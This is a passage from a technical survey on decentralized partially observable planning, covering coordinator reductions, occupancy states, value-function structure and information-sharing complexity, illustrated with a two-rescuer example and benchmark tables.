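- After each action, a protocol fixed in advance determines what each agent adds to the shared memory and what it keeps in its local memory.
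- Nothing ever leaves the shared memory, and the rule for updating a local memory does not depend on what the shared memory contains.

The independence assumption is weaker than it looks, because a modeller can treat noise that affects several agents as part of the state.

Under these assumptions, the team's problem is equivalent to a POMDP with the coordinator as its only decision-maker. The hidden state consists of the original state, the agents' latest observations and their local memories. The coordinator observes each new entry in the shared memory, and its actions are prescriptions. For every joint policy, the coordinator has a strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa. Dynamic programming therefore finds an optimal joint policy, and existing POMDP algorithms apply.

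The proof compares the two systems under the same random draws. The agents start with the same observations in both, and the prescriptions reproduce the agents' policies, so the first actions match. The next state and the contents of every memory then match too, and the same reasoning applies at each later stage. Because the two systems agree in every run, they also agree on average.

In the other direction, remembering its past prescriptions gives the coordinator no advantage over the agents, because an agent that knows the coordinator's strategy can reconstruct them from the shared memory. The first prescriptions depend only on the shared memory, and each later set depends only on the shared memory and the prescriptions before it.

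An agent's local memory may discard entries, which allows for devices with little storage. If the shared memory lost entries, the coordinator could no longer update its belief from one stage to the next, and the theorem would fail. If local memories depended on the contents of the shared memory, the whole shared memory would have to become part of the hidden state, which would then grow at every stage, making it hard to extend the method to an infinite horizon. With sets of fixed size and discounted costs, the extension works, and there is an optimal strategy that does not change over time.

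The plan-time game of Cunha and colleagues is more general in that each agent may have its own reward. This is a more substantial addition than the explicit use of public observations, which they emphasise. They say this use distinguishes their game from earlier versions, including one by Nayyar and co-authors, but the 2012 coordinator model already conditions on the shared memory, and one extension gives all agents a common observation before they act. When rewards differ, however, equal payoffs no longer determine the solutions.

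The extension with a common observation also covers full disclosure, where prescriptions reduce to actions and the coordinator's dynamic programme is the same as a single agent's. The basic model does not quite cover this case, because each agent's latest observation is still private when it acts.

### Where the idea came from

Nayyar and colleagues trace the idea of choosing rules to what they call the designer's approach, developed in Witsenhausen's 1973 paper on a standard form for sequential stochastic control and in Mahajan's 2008 doctoral thesis. A designer knows the model and picks the agents' rules stage by stage, but observes nothing while the system runs. The rules must therefore say what to do for every possible public history as well as every private one. In the example with the radio report, the designer must choose among all 256 pairs. The coordinator improves on this by waiting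 for the public information and then choosing a smaller rule that covers only private histories. Specialised versions of this step existed before the general theorem, for example for teams that share information periodically or after a delay.

Planning researchers reached the same idea by a different route. Oliehoek (2013), in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, starts from the fact that agents have no sufficient statistic while they act, meaning no summary that can replace their histories without loss. The best rules for one stage therefore depend on the rules chosen for earlier stages, even when all planning happens in advance. Oliehoek shows that a sufficient statistic does exist at planning time and can replace the entire past joint policy. Cunha and colleagues use such a statistic, the occupancy state, to replace the growing plan-time history.

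### What disclosure is needed for

A planner can direct agents without learning their observations because it only needs to know how likely those observations are. It evaluates a pair of rules for the rescuers by averaging the score over all possible positions of the victim and all possible signals. It can therefore evaluate every joint policy, and find the best one, without any disclosure. Cunha and colleagues prove that the payoffs always match, so their remark that the planner's view and the agents' view are equivalent under full disclosure does not mean that the payoffs match only in that case.

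When an agent in the plan-time game acts, it may know only its own rules and the public observations. Without the other agents' rules, which are part of the plan-time history, it may be unable to work out what the planner believes. Telling every agent the whole plan in advance solves this without revealing any observations. Full disclosure also solves it, because the shared belief then doesn't depend on past rules, and unlike sharing the plan, it reduces every rule to an action.

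Disclosure can also raise the payoff. With $p = -20$, no planner can get the rescuers more than 0 if they keep their signals private, but they can get 6.0 if they share them.

### Why a team's optimum carries over

In a common-payoff game, the planner and the agents choose from the same set of joint policies, and each joint policy earns the same payoff in the planner's problem as in the game. These equal payoffs are enough for the reduction, because they make the highest payoff and the joint policies that achieve it the same in both problems. Equilibria need a further check because they also depend on what each agent could do and know if it deviated alone.

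The planner can also restrict itself to rules that don't randomise. The payoff of a randomised joint policy is an average of the payoffs of deterministic ones, and no average exceeds its largest member. For the rescuers that leaves sixteen pairs of rules. Many of them are equivalent by symmetry, so seven rows cover them all:

| Rules of the two rescuers | Number of pairs | Expected score | At *p* = −20 | At *p* = −2 |
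|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their signals | 1 | 6 + 0.32*p* | −0.4 | 5.36 |
| Both do the opposite | 1 | −6 + 0.32*p* | −12.4 | −6.64 |
| One follows, one does the opposite | 2 | 0.68*p* | −13.6 | −1.36 |
| One follows, one always picks the same door | 4 | 3 + 0.5*p* | −7 | 2 |
| One does the opposite, one always picks the same door | 4 | −3 + 0.5*p* | −13 | −4 |
| Both always pick the same door as each other | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
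| One always goes left, one always goes right | 2 | *p* | −20 | −2 |

At $p = -2$, the rescuers do best when both follow their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. At $p = -20$, following the signals gives an expected score of −0.4, so they do better ignoring them and always entering the same door, which gives 0. The best choice changes at $p = -18.75$, where the expected score from following the signals, $6 + 0.32p$, equals zero.

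Whether private information is worth using depends on both the penalty for miscoordination and the accuracy of the signals, because more accurate signals disagree less often. Garrido-Merchán, who gives the best scores for both penalties, concludes that the penalty decides this and the quality of the information does not. But if each signal were correct with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, following the signals at $p = -20$ would earn $0.81 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 10 - 0.18 \times 20 = 4.4$, well above 0.

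The table also shows how the person-by-person approach can get stuck. Suppose $p = -20$ and both rescuers begin by following their signals, which gives an expected score of −0.4. If one of them switches to a fixed door, the score falls to −7, and if one switches to doing the opposite of its signal, it falls to −13.6. Neither rescuer can improve the score alone, so the process stops at −0.4. The planner changes both rules together and reaches 0.

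### Conditions for acting without a planner

The agents can carry out the planner's solution even though no planner exists. *Decentralized stochastic control* points out that the planner uses only information that every agent has, so each agent can do the planner's calculations itself. Sokota and colleagues picture each agent carrying an identical copy of the planner. All copies receive the same public observations and produce the same rules. Each agent then applies the rule meant for it, which works only as long as the copies stay identical.

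The copies need the same model of the game, including the initial belief, the transition and observation probabilities, and the reward. Garrido-Merchán stresses that a reduction that is valid for planning may be unusable for learning, because an agent that has not learned these probabilities cannot update the planner's belief. If two agents estimate slightly different models, their copies may choose different rules after the same public history.

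Every agent must receive each public observation, remember it, and be able to count on the others to do the same. A rescuer who misses the radio report may apply the rule meant for the other report.

The agents must also know the common plan and follow it, because otherwise they will draw wrong inferences from one another's public actions. No member of a team can gain by departing alone from an optimal plan, so departures usually come from mistakes or unfamiliar partners. Sokota and colleagues assume that whoever wants to maximise the payoff specifies all the agents, and they treat teamwork with partners designed by someone else as a separate problem.

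Finally, the copies must break ties the same way, as agents must even under full disclosure. At $p = -20$, "both go left" and "both go right" are equally optimal, but if the rescuers' copies pick different ones, the rescuers always split up and score −20, the worst result in the table. The two devices have the same problem when they are equally likely to have a packet and the plan allows only one to transmit. If each copy gives the turn to its own device, both may transmit and collide, and if each gives it to the other device, neither transmits.

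Training agents separately can produce the same failure. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. One training run settles on the first symbol and another on the second, so both runs reach a perfect score. But if an agent from one run is paired with an agent from the other, they score 0.

### The price of choosing rules

Choosing rules gives the planner far more options than choosing actions. An agent with $m$ possible private histories and $k$ actions has $k^m$ deterministic rules. The rescuers have only four rules each. Garrido-Merchán calculates that with three agents, eight private observations and four actions, each agent has 65,536 rules, and the planner faces about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations at a single stage. The number of possible histories also grows over time. A rescuer who has received five signals and shared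 none could have seen any of 32 sequences, and so has more than four billion possible rules.

No reduction can avoid this growth in every case, because finding an optimal joint policy for a team over a finite number of stages is NEXP-complete, which implies that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. The method is practical when the agents have little private information. The two devices have one private bit each, so the planner never has more than four pairs of rules to compare.

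In small games, the extra work improves results. Sokota and colleagues compared learning algorithms on six tiny team games modelled on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They tuned each algorithm over nine settings and averaged the results over 32 runs. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, solved all six games when it chose rules from the planner's point of view, and three when each agent used it independently. The other four methods, all designed for several agents, each solved between one and four games.

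Larger games require approximation. An earlier system, the Bayesian action decoder, scaled the planner's approach up to two-player Hanabi, but its approximations kept it from finding optimal joint policies even in games small enough to solve by brute force. Sokota and colleagues' algorithm generates many candidate sets of rules at each decision, estimates the value of each from its immediate reward and the public beliefs it could lead to, and uses the one with the highest estimate. In tests on two games with up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds of actions, it found an optimal joint policy in most runs of both.

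## The planner's state: a belief over the world and over what each agent knows

The plan-time history grows without end because every stage adds a set of decision rules and a public observation. A single agent avoids this problem by replacing its history with a belief about the hidden state. The planner can do something similar, but its belief must be a joint distribution over the hidden state and the agents' private histories, because the rules it chooses take those histories as inputs.

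The occupancy state does this job. It is the probability distribution over the hidden state $s$ and the list $h$ of all agents' private histories, given the plan-time history $y_t$:

$$\mu_t(s, h) = \Pr(s, h \mid y_t).$$

### The rescuers' eight numbers

Before either rescuer moves, the victim may be behind either door, and each rescuer may have heard "left" or "right", which makes eight combinations. The probability that the victim is on the left and both rescuers heard "left" is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, and the other seven probabilities are calculated in the same way.

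Now suppose the first rescuer takes the left door, in full view of everyone, before the second rescuer chooses.

| Victim | First rescuer heard | Second rescuer heard | Before anyone moves | After "left", if the rule was "follow your signal" | After "left", if the rule was "always go left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| left | left | right | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
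| left | right | left | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| left | right | right | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| right | right | right | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| right | right | left | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| right | left | right | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| right | left | left | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

If the first rescuer was following its signal, it must have heard "left". The planner then rules out the four combinations in which the rescuer heard "right" and doubles the probabilities of the other four so that they add up to 1. If the rescuer would have gone left whatever it heard, the planner's belief doesn't change.

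If a rescuer follows its signal only some of the time, its action partly reveals what it heard. Suppose the first rescuer goes left whenever it hears "left" and tosses a coin to choose a direction when it hears "right". Seeing it go left then raises the probability that the victim is on the left from 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.8 if it always followed its signal.

### Updating the belief

The general update multiplies three things that the planner knows: the old belief, the probability $\delta_t(a \mid h)$ that its rules produce the joint action $a$ when the private histories are $h$, and the model's probability $p(s', z, w \mid s, a)$ of the next state $s'$, the new private observations $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_n)$ and the public observation $w$:

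$$\mu_{t+1}(s', (h, a, z)) = \frac{\sum_s \mu_t(s,h)\, \delta_t(a \mid h)\, p(s', z, w \mid s, a)}{\Pr(w \mid \mu_t, \delta_t)}.$$

Here $(h, a, z)$ is the list of private histories after each agent has added its own action and its own new observation. The numerator sums over the old state $s$ because the planner no longer needs it. It doesn't sum over $h$, because the old private histories survive as part of the new ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $w$ at all:

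$$\Pr(w \mid \mu_t, \delta_t) = \sum_{s, h, a, s', z} \mu_t(s,h)\, \delta_t(a \mid h)\, p(s', z, w \mid s, a).$$

Under full disclosure, the rules give $a$ the same probability in every hidden state, so that probability cancels out of the update. Here it depends on $h$ and usually doesn't cancel. In the example, the probability of going left after hearing "right" is 0 under one rule and 1 under the other, and this alone makes the last two columns of the table differ.

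### Why the planner can forget the history

The occupancy state can safely replace the plan-time history only if it preserves everything in the history that matters for later decisions. Cunha and colleagues prove in three steps that it does.

The occupancy state predicts the expected reward, because the formula for $\rho_i$ in the plan-time game uses the history only through $\Pr(s, h \mid y_t)$, which is $\mu_t(s, h)$. The reward can therefore be written $\rho_i(\mu_t, \delta_t)$. The occupancy state also predicts the next public observation, because the formula for $\Pr(w \mid \mu_t, \delta_t)$ uses nothing else from the past. The update determines the next occupancy state from the current one, the rules, and the observation.

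The third property extends the argument beyond one stage. If two plan-time histories lead to the same occupancy state, they give the same expected reward now, the same probability of each public observation, and the same occupancy state after each observation. The same holds at every later stage, so any continuation of the plan yields the same expected reward after either history. For example, suppose the first rescuer had ignored its signal and tossed a coin. After everyone sees it go left, the belief is the same as under "always go left", so the planner has no reason to remember which rule the rescuer used.

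The planner needs the joint distribution of the victim's position and the rescuers' signals, because the signals are useful only to the extent that they are correlated with the position and with each other. Suppose it instead kept separate probabilities for the position and for each rescuer's signal. All three would be 0.5, and a planner that treated them as independent would expect the signals to disagree half the time. It would value "both follow their signals" at $0.5p$, when the true value is $6 + 0.32p$.

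Nayyar and colleagues point out that this result can't be proved one agent at a time. If one agent's policy depends on details of the public history that the belief leaves out, its partner may need those details to predict what it will do. But all the agents in a team can switch to belief-based rules together without doing worse.

Teammates who share a plan can compute the belief during play. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2024) stresses that opponents generally cannot, because the belief depends on both sides' decision rules and opponents have no reason to tell each other theirs.

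### Dynamic programming over occupancy states

For a common-payoff game, the best expected payoff from stage $t$ onwards satisfies

$$V_t(\mu) = \max_{\delta} \Big[ \rho(\mu, \delta) + \gamma \sum_w \Pr(w \mid \mu, \delta)\, V_{t+1}(\mu^{\delta, w}) \Big],$$

where $\mu^{\delta,w}$ is the updated occupancy state. This is the single-agent equation with occupancy states in place of beliefs and joint decision rules in place of actions.

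The rescuer example, with $p = -20$ and no discounting, illustrates what the second term contributes. The reward is zero until the second rescuer moves, so the first rescuer's rule matters only because it determines where the first rescuer goes and what information is revealed.

If the first rescuer follows its signal and goes left, the planner compares the second rescuer's four rules using the belief 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04. "Always go left" has an expected score of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$. "Follow your signal" scores $-0.4$, because the second rescuer hears "right" 32% of the time and then splits up the pair. The other two rules score even lower. By symmetry, the value is also 6 if the first rescuer goes right. If the first rescuer's rule is to go left whatever it hears, the second does best by joining it, and the expected score is 0. If the first does the opposite of its signal,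 the best expected score is −6.

The planner therefore tells the first rescuer to follow its signal and the second to follow the first. At this penalty, the best possible score is 0 when neither can see the other. It rises to 6 when the second can see which door the first chose, because that choice reveals the first rescuer's signal without any announcement. Fully disclosing both signals also gives 6.

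In this game, the informative rule also sends the first rescuer to the likelier door, so signalling sacrifices no immediate reward. In other games, an agent may have to give up some immediate reward to choose an action that its teammates can interpret. The equation covers this trade-off because $\rho$ includes the immediate loss and $V_{t+1}$ includes the benefit of the better-informed belief.

For a zero-sum game, Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye replace the maximum with a maximum over one player's rules and a minimum over the other's. This gives the correct value but does not establish whether the resulting policies are safe to play.

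### When the next belief is random

Some papers describe the planner's problem as deterministic and others as stochastic. The difference is whether anything public happens.

*Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, by Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, uses a model with no public observations. The planner learns nothing while the game runs, so $\mu_t$ and $\delta_t$ determine $\mu_{t+1}$ and the sum over $w$ disappears. The agents still face chance events, but the distribution already accounts for them. For instance, if nobody sees the first rescuer move, the eight probabilities stay the same, and each combination gains a record of the door the first rescuer took. The planner can work this out before the rescue begins. Garrido-Merchán therefore describes a common-payoff game as a deterministic Markov decision process over occupancy states.

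When an observation is public, the planner's next state depends on it. Under "follow your signal", a visible move is equally likely to be left or right, and each leads to a different occupancy state. The next state is therefore random to the planner until the observation arrives, after which the update is deterministic.

When a game goes on forever, the team's optimal strategy is a fixed map from beliefs to rules. If the agents share nothing, however, the belief changes along a deterministic path, so the rules they use may change from stage to stage, as Nayyar and colleagues point out.

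### One idea under several names

The occupancy state comes from the planning literature. Dibangoye and colleagues define it given only the initial distribution and the past decision rules, while Cunha and colleagues add the public observations. Control theorists speak of a common information state or common-information belief, and Kao and Subramanian (2021), in *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call their version the belief common state. These distributions differ mainly in how much private data they keep:

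| Name | What it is conditional on | What it covers besides the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state | Everything one observer knows | Nothing |
| Occupancy state | The initial belief, past decision rules and any public observations | Every agent's full private history |
| Belief common state | Common observations and past decision rules | Every agent's full private history |
| Common information state | The shared memory and past decision rules | Each agent's latest observation and local memory |
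| Private occupancy state | One agent's own history and the other agents' past decision rules | The other agents' private histories |

The term "public belief state" is common in research on games such as poker and Hanabi. This belief is also conditioned on public information and on how the players choose their actions. In a card game, it usually ranges over the players' possible hands, because the hidden cards are most of the hidden state.

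The common information state can be much smaller than the occupancy state, because an agent's local memory need not contain its whole history. If all actions are public, as with the first rescuer's door, the belief has to cover only observations. If agents share everything after a fixed delay, the belief has to cover only what they have not yet shared.

Nayyar and colleagues also show that the planner can leave the latest observations out of its belief. The probabilities of those observations depend only on the current state and on noise with a known distribution, so the planner can always recompute them. At the start of the rescue problem, the planner needs to store only two probabilities, 0.5 for each door, and can compute all eight from them.

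Under full disclosure, the planner's state reduces to only the belief about the hidden state. In the older designer-based approach, the state is still a joint distribution over the hidden state and every public observation so far.

The occupancy state can shrink even when the agents know different things. In a one-sided game, one agent sees the state and everything the other sees. The less informed agent has no private information, and the better informed agent needs only the current state, so an ordinary belief state is enough. If every agent sees the state, the occupancy state is that state.

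### The shape of the value function in a team

Like single-agent beliefs, occupancy states are infinitely many, so algorithms must infer the value at one from the values at others. The shape of the value function determines how well they can do this.

For a fixed joint policy, the expected payoff is linear in the occupancy state, because it is an average of the payoffs from each $(s,h)$ weighted by $\mu(s,h)$. A team picks the best joint policy, and it needs to consider only finitely many, because randomising doesn't help and the game ends after a fixed number of stages. The value function is therefore the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which makes it piecewise linear and convex. Cunha and colleagues credit this result to a 2016 paper by Dibangoye and co-authors and give a simpler proof.

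To see the shape, return to the rescuers who move at the same time, with $p = -2$, and let $q$ be the prior probability that the victim is on the left. All eight entries are linear in $q$. Following both signals earns 5.36 for any $q$, both going left earns $20q - 10$, and both going right earns $10 - 20q$. No other pair of rules is ever best, so

$$V(q) = \max(5.36,\; 20q - 10,\; 10 - 20q).$$

The function is flat in the middle and rises on both sides. The rescuers should use their signals unless the prior for one door exceeds 0.768, in which case they should ignore them.

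Solving the problem at $q = 0.9$ shows that both agents should go left. This policy earns $20q - 10$ at every $q$, so it also gives a lower bound on the value everywhere. Solving at 0.1 and 0.5 as well is enough to recover the whole function. Dibangoye and colleagues emphasise this ability to generalise, which allows single-agent algorithms to work on occupancy states too.

### The shape when there is an opponent

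The same argument fails in a zero-sum game because the opponent's choice adds a minimum. In an example from Cunha and colleagues, two agents each choose whether to listen or open a door that hides either treasure or a tiger. Agent 1 receives 1 if both listen, 2 if both open and find treasure, −2 if both open and find the tiger, and 0 otherwise. Let $q$ be the probability of treasure.

If the agents share this payoff, the value is $\max(1,\, 4q - 2)$, which is piecewise linear and convex. If agent 2 loses what agent 1 wins, solving the matrix game gives a value of 0 up to $q = 0.5$ and

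$$V(q) = \frac{4q-2}{4q-1}$$

above that. This function bends upwards at 0.5 and downwards afterwards, so it is neither convex nor concave. At $q = 0.75$ it equals 0.5, well above the average of its values at 0.5 and 1, which is about 0.33.

Researchers have looked for weaker properties that still help. The main ones follow from splitting the occupancy state into the probability of each of agent 2's private histories and what each history implies about everything else:

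$$\mu(s, h_1, h_2) = \mu^m(h_2)\, \mu^c(s, h_1 \mid h_2).$$

In the table's "follow your signal" column, for example, the second rescuer has heard "left" with probability 0.68 and "right" with probability 0.32. The victim is on the left with probability 0.941 if the second rescuer heard "left" and 0.5 if they heard "right".

Agent 2 can choose its best reply separately for each private history it might have. The value to agent 1 is therefore

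$$V_t(\mu) = \max_{\pi_1} \sum_{h_2} \mu^m(h_2) \min_{\pi_2} \alpha_{\pi_1, \pi_2}(\mu^c_{h_2}),$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are policies for the remaining stages, $\mu^c_{h_2}$ is the distribution implied by $h_2$, and $\alpha$ is agent 1's expected payoff, which is linear in that distribution. Escudie and co-authors state a result of this form and use it to reduce the number of constraints in their solver exponentially.

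Wiggers and co-authors proved in 2016 that the value is convex in $\mu^m$ when $\mu^c$ is fixed. Fixing $\mu^c$ turns each minimum in the formula into a constant, which leaves a maximum of linear functions. But two occupancy states that arise from different past rules usually differ in $\mu^c$, and the property then doesn't relate their values.

Delage and co-authors added such a link in 2023 by proving that the value is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the values of two occupancy states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. If no reward exceeds $c$ in size and $k$ stages remain, that multiple is $c(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, the largest total reward still available. With $c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten stages left, it is about 6.5. Two occupancy states whose entries differ by 0.2 in total could then differ in value by up to 1.3, more than the largest reward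 available in a single stage. The bound holds for any two occupancy states but is often too loose to be informative.

Cunha and colleagues offer two further properties. The first is that if an occupancy state is written as a mixture of agent 2's private occupancy states, one for each private history agent 2 might have, the value is convex in the mixture's weights. This is a modest gain over the 2016 result, because the property doesn't relate one private occupancy state to another. Cunha and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help at the first stage, when no one has observed anything and the mixture has only one component. In one-sided games, however, the private occupancy states reduce to the states of the world, and the value is convex in the ordinary belief.

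The second property is that the value is a maximum of concave functions of the occupancy state itself. This is useful because each concave function gives the payoff that a particular policy of agent 1 guarantees at every occupancy state. A function computed at one occupancy state therefore gives a valid lower bound on the value at all the others, even at the first stage. Without the link to policies, the property would be of little use, since any Lipschitz function is a maximum of concave functions.

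For leader-follower games, Cunha and colleagues prove that the leader's value is convex in the weights on the follower's private occupancy states. Once the leader has committed to a policy, the follower replies separately to each private history, so the leader's payoff is again a weighted sum. The second property has no counterpart here, because the follower maximises its own payoff, and a small change in its beliefs can change its reply and make the leader's payoff jump.

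### Smaller states and what they cost

The occupancy state grows quickly. If each rescuer has received five private signals and the victim has not moved, the occupancy state has $2 \times 32 \times 32 = 2{,}048$ entries. But the order of the signals doesn't matter, so each rescuer can keep only the number of times it heard "left", which takes six values. The occupancy state then has 72 entries, and each rescuer has 64 deterministic rules instead of more than four billion. The planner can do as well with these counts as with the full sequences, because the count determines how likely the victim is to be behind each door, and the partner's signals depend on this rescuer's signals only through the victim's position.

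Dibangoye and colleagues give two conditions for compressing each agent's private history into a summary without loss. The agent must be able to compute its new summary from its old summary, its action and its new observation, and the summary must predict the expected reward as well as the full history does. If every agent's summary meets both conditions, a distribution over hidden states and summaries can replace the occupancy state.

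Their example shows that neither condition is enough alone. Three agents try to reach a goal, and each stage before they arrive costs one unit. The probability of being at the goal predicts the cost exactly, but an agent can't update it without knowing more about where all the agents are. The latest observation is easy to update, but it leaves out earlier evidence that helps predict the cost.

A summary that only roughly satisfies the conditions can still have a bounded planning loss. For a single agent, Kao and Subramanian cite a result in which $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the predicted reward and $\delta$ bounds the error in the predicted distribution of the next observation. The loss from planning with the summary is at most linear in $\epsilon$, in $\delta$ and in the number of stages left, and it is zero when $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero.

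Kao and Subramanian extend this approach to teams whose members all see the shared reward. They compress each agent's private history and the planner's history separately, and bound the loss in terms of the compression errors and the number of remaining stages. An earlier bound applied only to summaries that give every history its own code, and such summaries can't reduce the number of rules. Agents can also learn approximate summaries without a model of the game, by training them to predict rewards and observations.

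## Partial, one-way and delayed disclosure, and what it saves

A rescuer can shorten its private history without disclosing anything by counting "left" signals rather than remembering their order. Disclosure instead shortens private histories by moving observations into the public history. Full disclosure moves all of them, which may be impossible or impractical. Moving only some can save the planner most of what full disclosure would, sometimes with no loss to the agents.

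### Private histories are in the exponent

An agent with $k$ actions and $m$ possible private histories has $k^m$ deterministic rules, so a rescuer has four. Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, multiply these numbers across agents to count the planner's joint rules. An agent with three actions and four possible observations has $3^4 = 81$ rules, and two such agents have $81^2 = 6{,}561$ joint rules.

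Suppose each of these two agents announces which half of its four possible observations contains the latest one. Each then has two possible private histories and $3^2 = 9$ rules, so the planner faces four public cases with 81 joint rules in each, or 324 in total. If the agents announce everything, there are 16 public cases with nine joint actions in each, or 144 in total. With no announcement there would be 6,561 joint rules, so the first bit from each agent reduces the total by about 95%, and the second bit removes about another 3% of the original total.

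Disclosure doesn't reduce the total number of histories. Liu and Zhang (2023) prove in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that, if agents never forget anything, the number of public histories times the number of joint private histories at stage $h$ is at least $(OA)^{h-1}$ under every sharing arrangement, where $O$ and $A$ are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. Disclosure helps because one more public history only adds one more case to solve, while one more private history multiplies the number of rules an agent can choose from by its number of actions.

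### From NEXP to polynomial time

The same difference appears in the worst-case complexity of finding an optimal joint policy over a finite number of stages:

| What the agents know when they act | Worst-case complexity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Their own observations | NEXP-complete | At least two agents |
| Everyone's observations and past actions | PSPACE-complete | Disclosure is full and free, but the pooled observations may leave the state uncertain |
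| Everyone's observations and past actions | Polynomial | Disclosure is full and free, and the pooled observations reveal the state |

In all three results, the problem's size includes the number of stages. Bernstein and co-authors proved the first in 2002. The second follows from a 1987 theorem by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about a single agent with partial observations, since full disclosure turns a team into such an agent. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but may still take a very long time. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, by Pynadath and Tambe, gives the corresponding results for teams.

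In the polynomial case, the planner works backwards through an ordinary Markov decision process, comparing every joint action in every state at each stage. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, but a full description of the game has to list them anyway.

Observations that together reveal the state help only if the agents can share them. When one robot sees only a target's row and another only its column, the problem stays in the NEXP-complete class until they communicate, and they must be able to do so without penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein concluded in 2004 that allowing agents to communicate does not by itself change the worst case. If messages carry a penalty, an agent must use its private information to decide whether to send one, and the planner again has to choose rules for making that decision.

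Liu and Zhang show that finding the best joint rule for a single stage is NP-hard even with two agents, so the difficulty does not come only from long horizons.

### One message between the rescuers

These results cover the worst case, and a particular game may need far less than full disclosure. Suppose the first rescuer tells the second its signal, and both go to the door it indicates. They score 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, which averages 6.0 whatever $p$ is. The message has the same effect as letting the second rescuer see which door the first chose. When $p$ is zero or negative, 6.0 is also the best score under full disclosure. The second rescuer's signal doesn't help because it is no more accurate than the first rescuer's. If the signals agree, the choice of door doesn't change, and if they disagree, the victim is equally likely to be behind either door, so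 the pair can still follow the first signal without lowering their expected score.

Without any message, the best score for negative $p$ is the larger of 0 and $6 + 0.32p$. The message therefore adds $0.32|p|$ to the score down to $p = -18.75$, and 6 for any lower $p$. At $p = -2$ it adds only 0.64, while at $p = -20$ it adds 6 by making the signals usable again. When $p$ is positive, even full disclosure adds nothing, because the rescuers can already get the same score by following their own signals or, once $p$ exceeds about 8.8, by always taking different doors.

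Full disclosure is thus sufficient for the best score but not necessary. With one-way disclosure, however, the score can depend on who sends the message. If the second rescuer's signal were correct with probability 0.9, full disclosure would earn 8. At $p = -20$, a message from the second rescuer to the first would also earn 8, but a message from the first to the second would still earn only 6. In that case, the second rescuer would know which door was likelier but could not tell its partner.

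### Chains of one-way disclosure

One-way disclosure also makes the planner's search easier. Let agent 1 tell agent 2 its observation $o_1$, let $o_2$ be agent 2's own observation, and let $q$ be the expected payoff given both observations and both actions. The best the pair can do in one stage is

$$\sum_{o_1} \max_{a_1} \sum_{o_2} \Pr(o_1, o_2) \max_{a_2} q(o_1, o_2, a_1, a_2).$$

Agent 2 knows everything agent 1 knew, so it also knows what agent 1 will do. Its best action after one observation doesn't depend on what it would have done after another, so the planner can choose each separately. With four observations and three actions per agent, the planner evaluates $4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 = 144$ combinations, as many as under full disclosure. The only difference is that agent 1 must choose before $o_2$ is known. Without the message, agent 2 must use the same action for every value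 of $o_1$, and the formula no longer applies.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a chain of agents. Each agent immediately sees the actions and observations of everyone below it. The bottom agent therefore has no private information, and the top agent sees everything. The paper's example is a platoon of self-driving vehicles in which each passes its data to the vehicle behind.

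The planner fixes a candidate plan for the later stages, then goes up the chain, picking an action for one agent at a time given that agent's history and the actions already chosen for the agents below. It repeats this for every candidate plan and keeps the best result. The work for one stage and one candidate grows linearly with the number of agents, actions and nodes in the resulting tree. The number of nodes still grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of agents, so one of the original two exponentials remains. To shrink the tree, the planner merges histories that lead to the same beliefs about the agents further up and, at the top, about the state.

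Peralez and colleagues compared this planner with one that chooses all agents' rules at once by mixed-integer programming. Both planned for 30 stages on one processor core with a 30-minute limit. The times below are for a single backup, which recalculates the best rules at one occupancy state. A complete solution requires many backups.

| Problem | Agents | Hierarchical planner: seconds per backup | Hierarchical planner: value | Integer programming: seconds per backup | Integer programming: value |
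|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 1.05 | 262.50 | 141.72 | 218.81 |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 0.19 | 310.07 | 835.96 | 283.05 |
| Meeting on a grid | 2 | 0.61 | 24.44 | 1,329.33 | 24.33 |
| Shared radio channel | 4 | 0.07 | 24.94 | 223.26 | 24.94 |
| Shared radio channel | 10 | 139.82 | 27.75 | out of time | – |

The hierarchical planner is far faster, but how much it improves the policy's value varies. On the four-device channel, the slower planner and independent Q-learning both found equally good policies. With ten devices, independent learning reached a value of 24.84, compared with 27.75 for the hierarchical planner. The remaining exponential growth in computation is evident in the six-agent tiger problem, where one backup took the hierarchical planner more than 15 minutes.

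### Choosing rules one agent at a time

Part of this saving is available without any disclosure. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) keep the agents' information private and let them act at the same time, but have the planner choose their rules in sequence. A game with $n$ agents and $T$ stages becomes a planning problem with $nT$ steps. At each step, the planner knows the rules it has chosen for earlier agents and takes the later ones from a candidate plan, so it can pick the current agent's action separately for each private history. With $m$ private histories and $k$ actions, this takes $m \times k$ comparisons instead of the $k^m$ needed to go through every rule.

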